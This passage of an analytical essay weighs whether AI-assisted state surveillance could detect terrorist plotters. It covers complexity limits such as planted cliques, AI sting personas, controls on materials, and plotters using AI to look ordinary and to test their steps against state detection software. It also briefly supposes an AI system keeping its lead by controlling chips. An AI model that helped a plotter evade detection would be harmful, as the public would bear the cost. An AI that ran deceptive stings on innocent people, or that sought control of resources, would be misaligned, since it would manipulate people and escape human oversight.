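AI solved so many problems in this field in the autumn of 2026 that any older statement about what computers can't do needs checking. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, and none of the titles concerns planted cliques. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

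One of the solutions, a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, does help a little, because Kunisky and Mao's method relies on such multiplication. With it, finding the group of 332 should take about a fifth as many steps, again ignoring constant factors. It does not make any smaller group detectable at that speed.

Later that month OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle with *n* on/off switches must grow like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. The hypothesis had implied that trying every group was close to the best general way to find a clique of a given size. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this claim about cliques may still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds.

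Other hypotheses of this kind were refuted within weeks. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, used AI to refute one about links that join three or more people at a time, such as a record of who attended the same small meeting. The obvious method for finding four people, among *n*, of whom every three had met as a trio takes about *n*⁴ steps. The new method takes about *n* to the power of 3.99999, which for a million people saves roughly one step in 7,000. Fischer did not try to improve the figure, because the aim was to show that some saving was possible.

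The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is equally far from practical use. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traces the constants through OpenAI's proof. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees a faster method than trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, and no computer could write down a puzzle that large.

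As far as published research shows, the gap remains. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* that no known polynomial-time method works on groups far smaller than √*n*. They were confident enough that the problem is hard to base an encryption scheme on it, together with a second unproved assumption.

Their confidence rests partly on proofs that particular families of methods must fail, such as tests that combine only a limited number of links at a time. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) notes that the limits of such tests match those of the best known algorithms for many problems. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't cover every possible method, and researchers have reason to be less sure of their remaining assumptions now that several of the field's favourites have failed.

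The broader question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will find a proof in his lifetime. He says the field currently has no good approaches, and compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. Even a proof that some such problems are hard would not settle whether the planted clique problem is hard, because it would concern the worst possible networks, not typical random ones.

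### How far this is from a real social network

In the model, everybody knows half a million people. If each of the million people instead had about 200 randomly chosen contacts, only about three cliques of four would form by chance, and the probability of even one clique of five would be about one in a billion. Software could therefore find a secret cell of five almost at once.

In real contact data, families, offices and football teams form vast numbers of cliques of five, so a terrorist cell of five that met regularly would look like any of them. The state would fail because it had too many matches, however fast the computation. A careful cell also avoids forming a clique. Its members may communicate through one courier, or not at all.

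The planted clique problem therefore proves that unlimited data does not guarantee an answer, but it is weak evidence about ordinary surveillance. It is more relevant when someone deliberately hides a structure, as cryptographers do.

### Creating new evidence

All these limits on inference rest on the assumption that the state only observes. A capable state could also act and then observe how people respond. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the responses are new data.

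The simplest step is to add a sensor. A camera above a desk can record a message before its author encrypts it, and a microphone next to a hidden machine can pick up a hum that a satellite cannot detect. The state could also have an AI call each of the million people its test had flagged and ask about the purchase that looked odd. Most innocent people could explain the purchase, while a plotter might have only seconds to invent a story that matched the records.

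Stings could provide stronger evidence. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build a posting history over months and then join private Signal and Telegram groups. Such personas could also offer a suspected plotter a weapon or a collaborator. If 30% of real plotters would accept, but only one innocent person in 100,000 would, accepting would have a likelihood ratio of 30,000. That is about 15 bits of evidence, so the records would need to supply only 11 more.

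In the worldwide search, a test of the records that caught half the plotters and flagged one innocent person in 5,400 would be good enough. Personas would approach 50 plotters and about 1.5 million innocent people. About 15 of each would accept, giving detectives a list on which about half the names were plotters. At $4 an approach, this would cost about $6 million.

The plan depends on the figure of one in 100,000, which is invented. A sting tests whether someone will accept an offer, not whether they were already planning an attack. A more persuasive AI would win over more cautious plotters, but also more people who were lonely, angry or easily led. If one innocent person in 1,000 said yes, the personas would catch 1,500 innocent people along with the same 15 plotters, and some of those 1,500 might never have considered violence before the AI suggested it.

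Plotters would also learn to refuse strangers, which would make the sting worse at detecting them. It could still protect people. If nine out of ten offers of help came from the police, a plotter who needed three separate helpers would have a one in 1,000 chance of avoiding the police all three times. The sting would not affect a plotter who needed no help.

Restricting a material can turn an innocent act into a suspicious one. Suppose one person in 100 buys a certain chemical each year. A purchase then provides at most 6.6 bits of evidence. If the state licensed a few companies to use the chemical, and only one innocent person in a million still tried to get it illegally, an attempt would provide up to 20 bits. The restriction would also make the chemical harder to get.

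### When does this become control of everyone?

One way to tell whether a measure relies on detection is to ask whether it would still work if the state had no idea who the plotters were. A ban on a chemical, a curfew or a rule that nobody may enter a laboratory alone would still prevent attacks because it restrains everyone equally, but a camera that helps the police pick out a suspect would not.

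Control is already common by this test, and much of it is harmless. Hardly anyone needs highly enriched uranium, so guarding it doesn't affect most people. Screening DNA orders inconveniences some laboratories. The burden grows with the number of innocent people who use what is controlled. If a weapon needed only glass, metal and a battery, as in Bostrom's example, controlling the ingredients would interfere with everyone's daily life.

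Stings shift from investigation towards control as the state uses them on more people. An undercover officer who approaches one suspect after a tip is investigating that suspect. If AI personas approached 1.5 million innocent people, everyone would have to wonder whether a new friend online was real. Seth Lazar, a philosopher whom Ball interviewed, said that language models "could just as easily be snitches". People planning a strike or a protest would have to worry about AI informers as much as people planning a bombing.

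A frightened state has reason to move in this direction, because when the possible harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance that someone is a plotter can justify an investigation. Cheap AI makes it possible to investigate everyone. If the investigations can't tell who is dangerous, the state can only accept the risk, make attacks less destructive or restrict what everyone can do. Those restrictions would be much easier to impose than they are today if the state had already built the cameras and the personas.

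### If the plotters have AI too

Other people, including would-be recruits, exposed many of the plots described earlier. If AI can do the work of a chemist, an engineer and a forger, a plotter no longer has to recruit them or trust them with the secret.

AI could also help a plotter look ordinary. It could rewrite every post in a neutral style, plan purchases to fit a believable hobby, and warn against journeys that would stand out. If the plotter obtained a copy of the state's software, the AI could test each step against it in private, whereas the terrorists in the Carnival Booth argument had to take real flights to learn which of them the profile missed.

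Modest gains of this kind add up. If a plotter does the suspicious thing on 10% of days and needs 180 days to prepare, the state would collect about 38 bits of evidence, assuming the days are independent. It needs 26. If AI halved the evidence the plotter gives away each day and cut the preparation to 30 days, the state would collect about three bits, only slightly more than the best courtroom risk scores provide.

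But a plotter who relies on a chatbot may reveal the plot, because the company that runs it can read what users ask. In the Florida case, the company's report led to an arrest. A plotter could avoid this by running an openly available model on a private computer, but that model would be weaker than the state's. A state or AI system that was far ahead of everyone else might try to keep its lead by controlling the chips that AI runs on, which are much easier to track than people's intentions.

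Having far better AI than plotters have would help the state most where a plot has to leave a distinctive trace. An AI adviser can tell a plotter how to behave like everybody else online, but the plotter still needs equipment to grow a pathogen or material to make a bomb. If a plot needs nothing unusual until the last moment, the plotter only needs enough skill to seem normal, and once they have it, extra intelligence gives the state no advantage.
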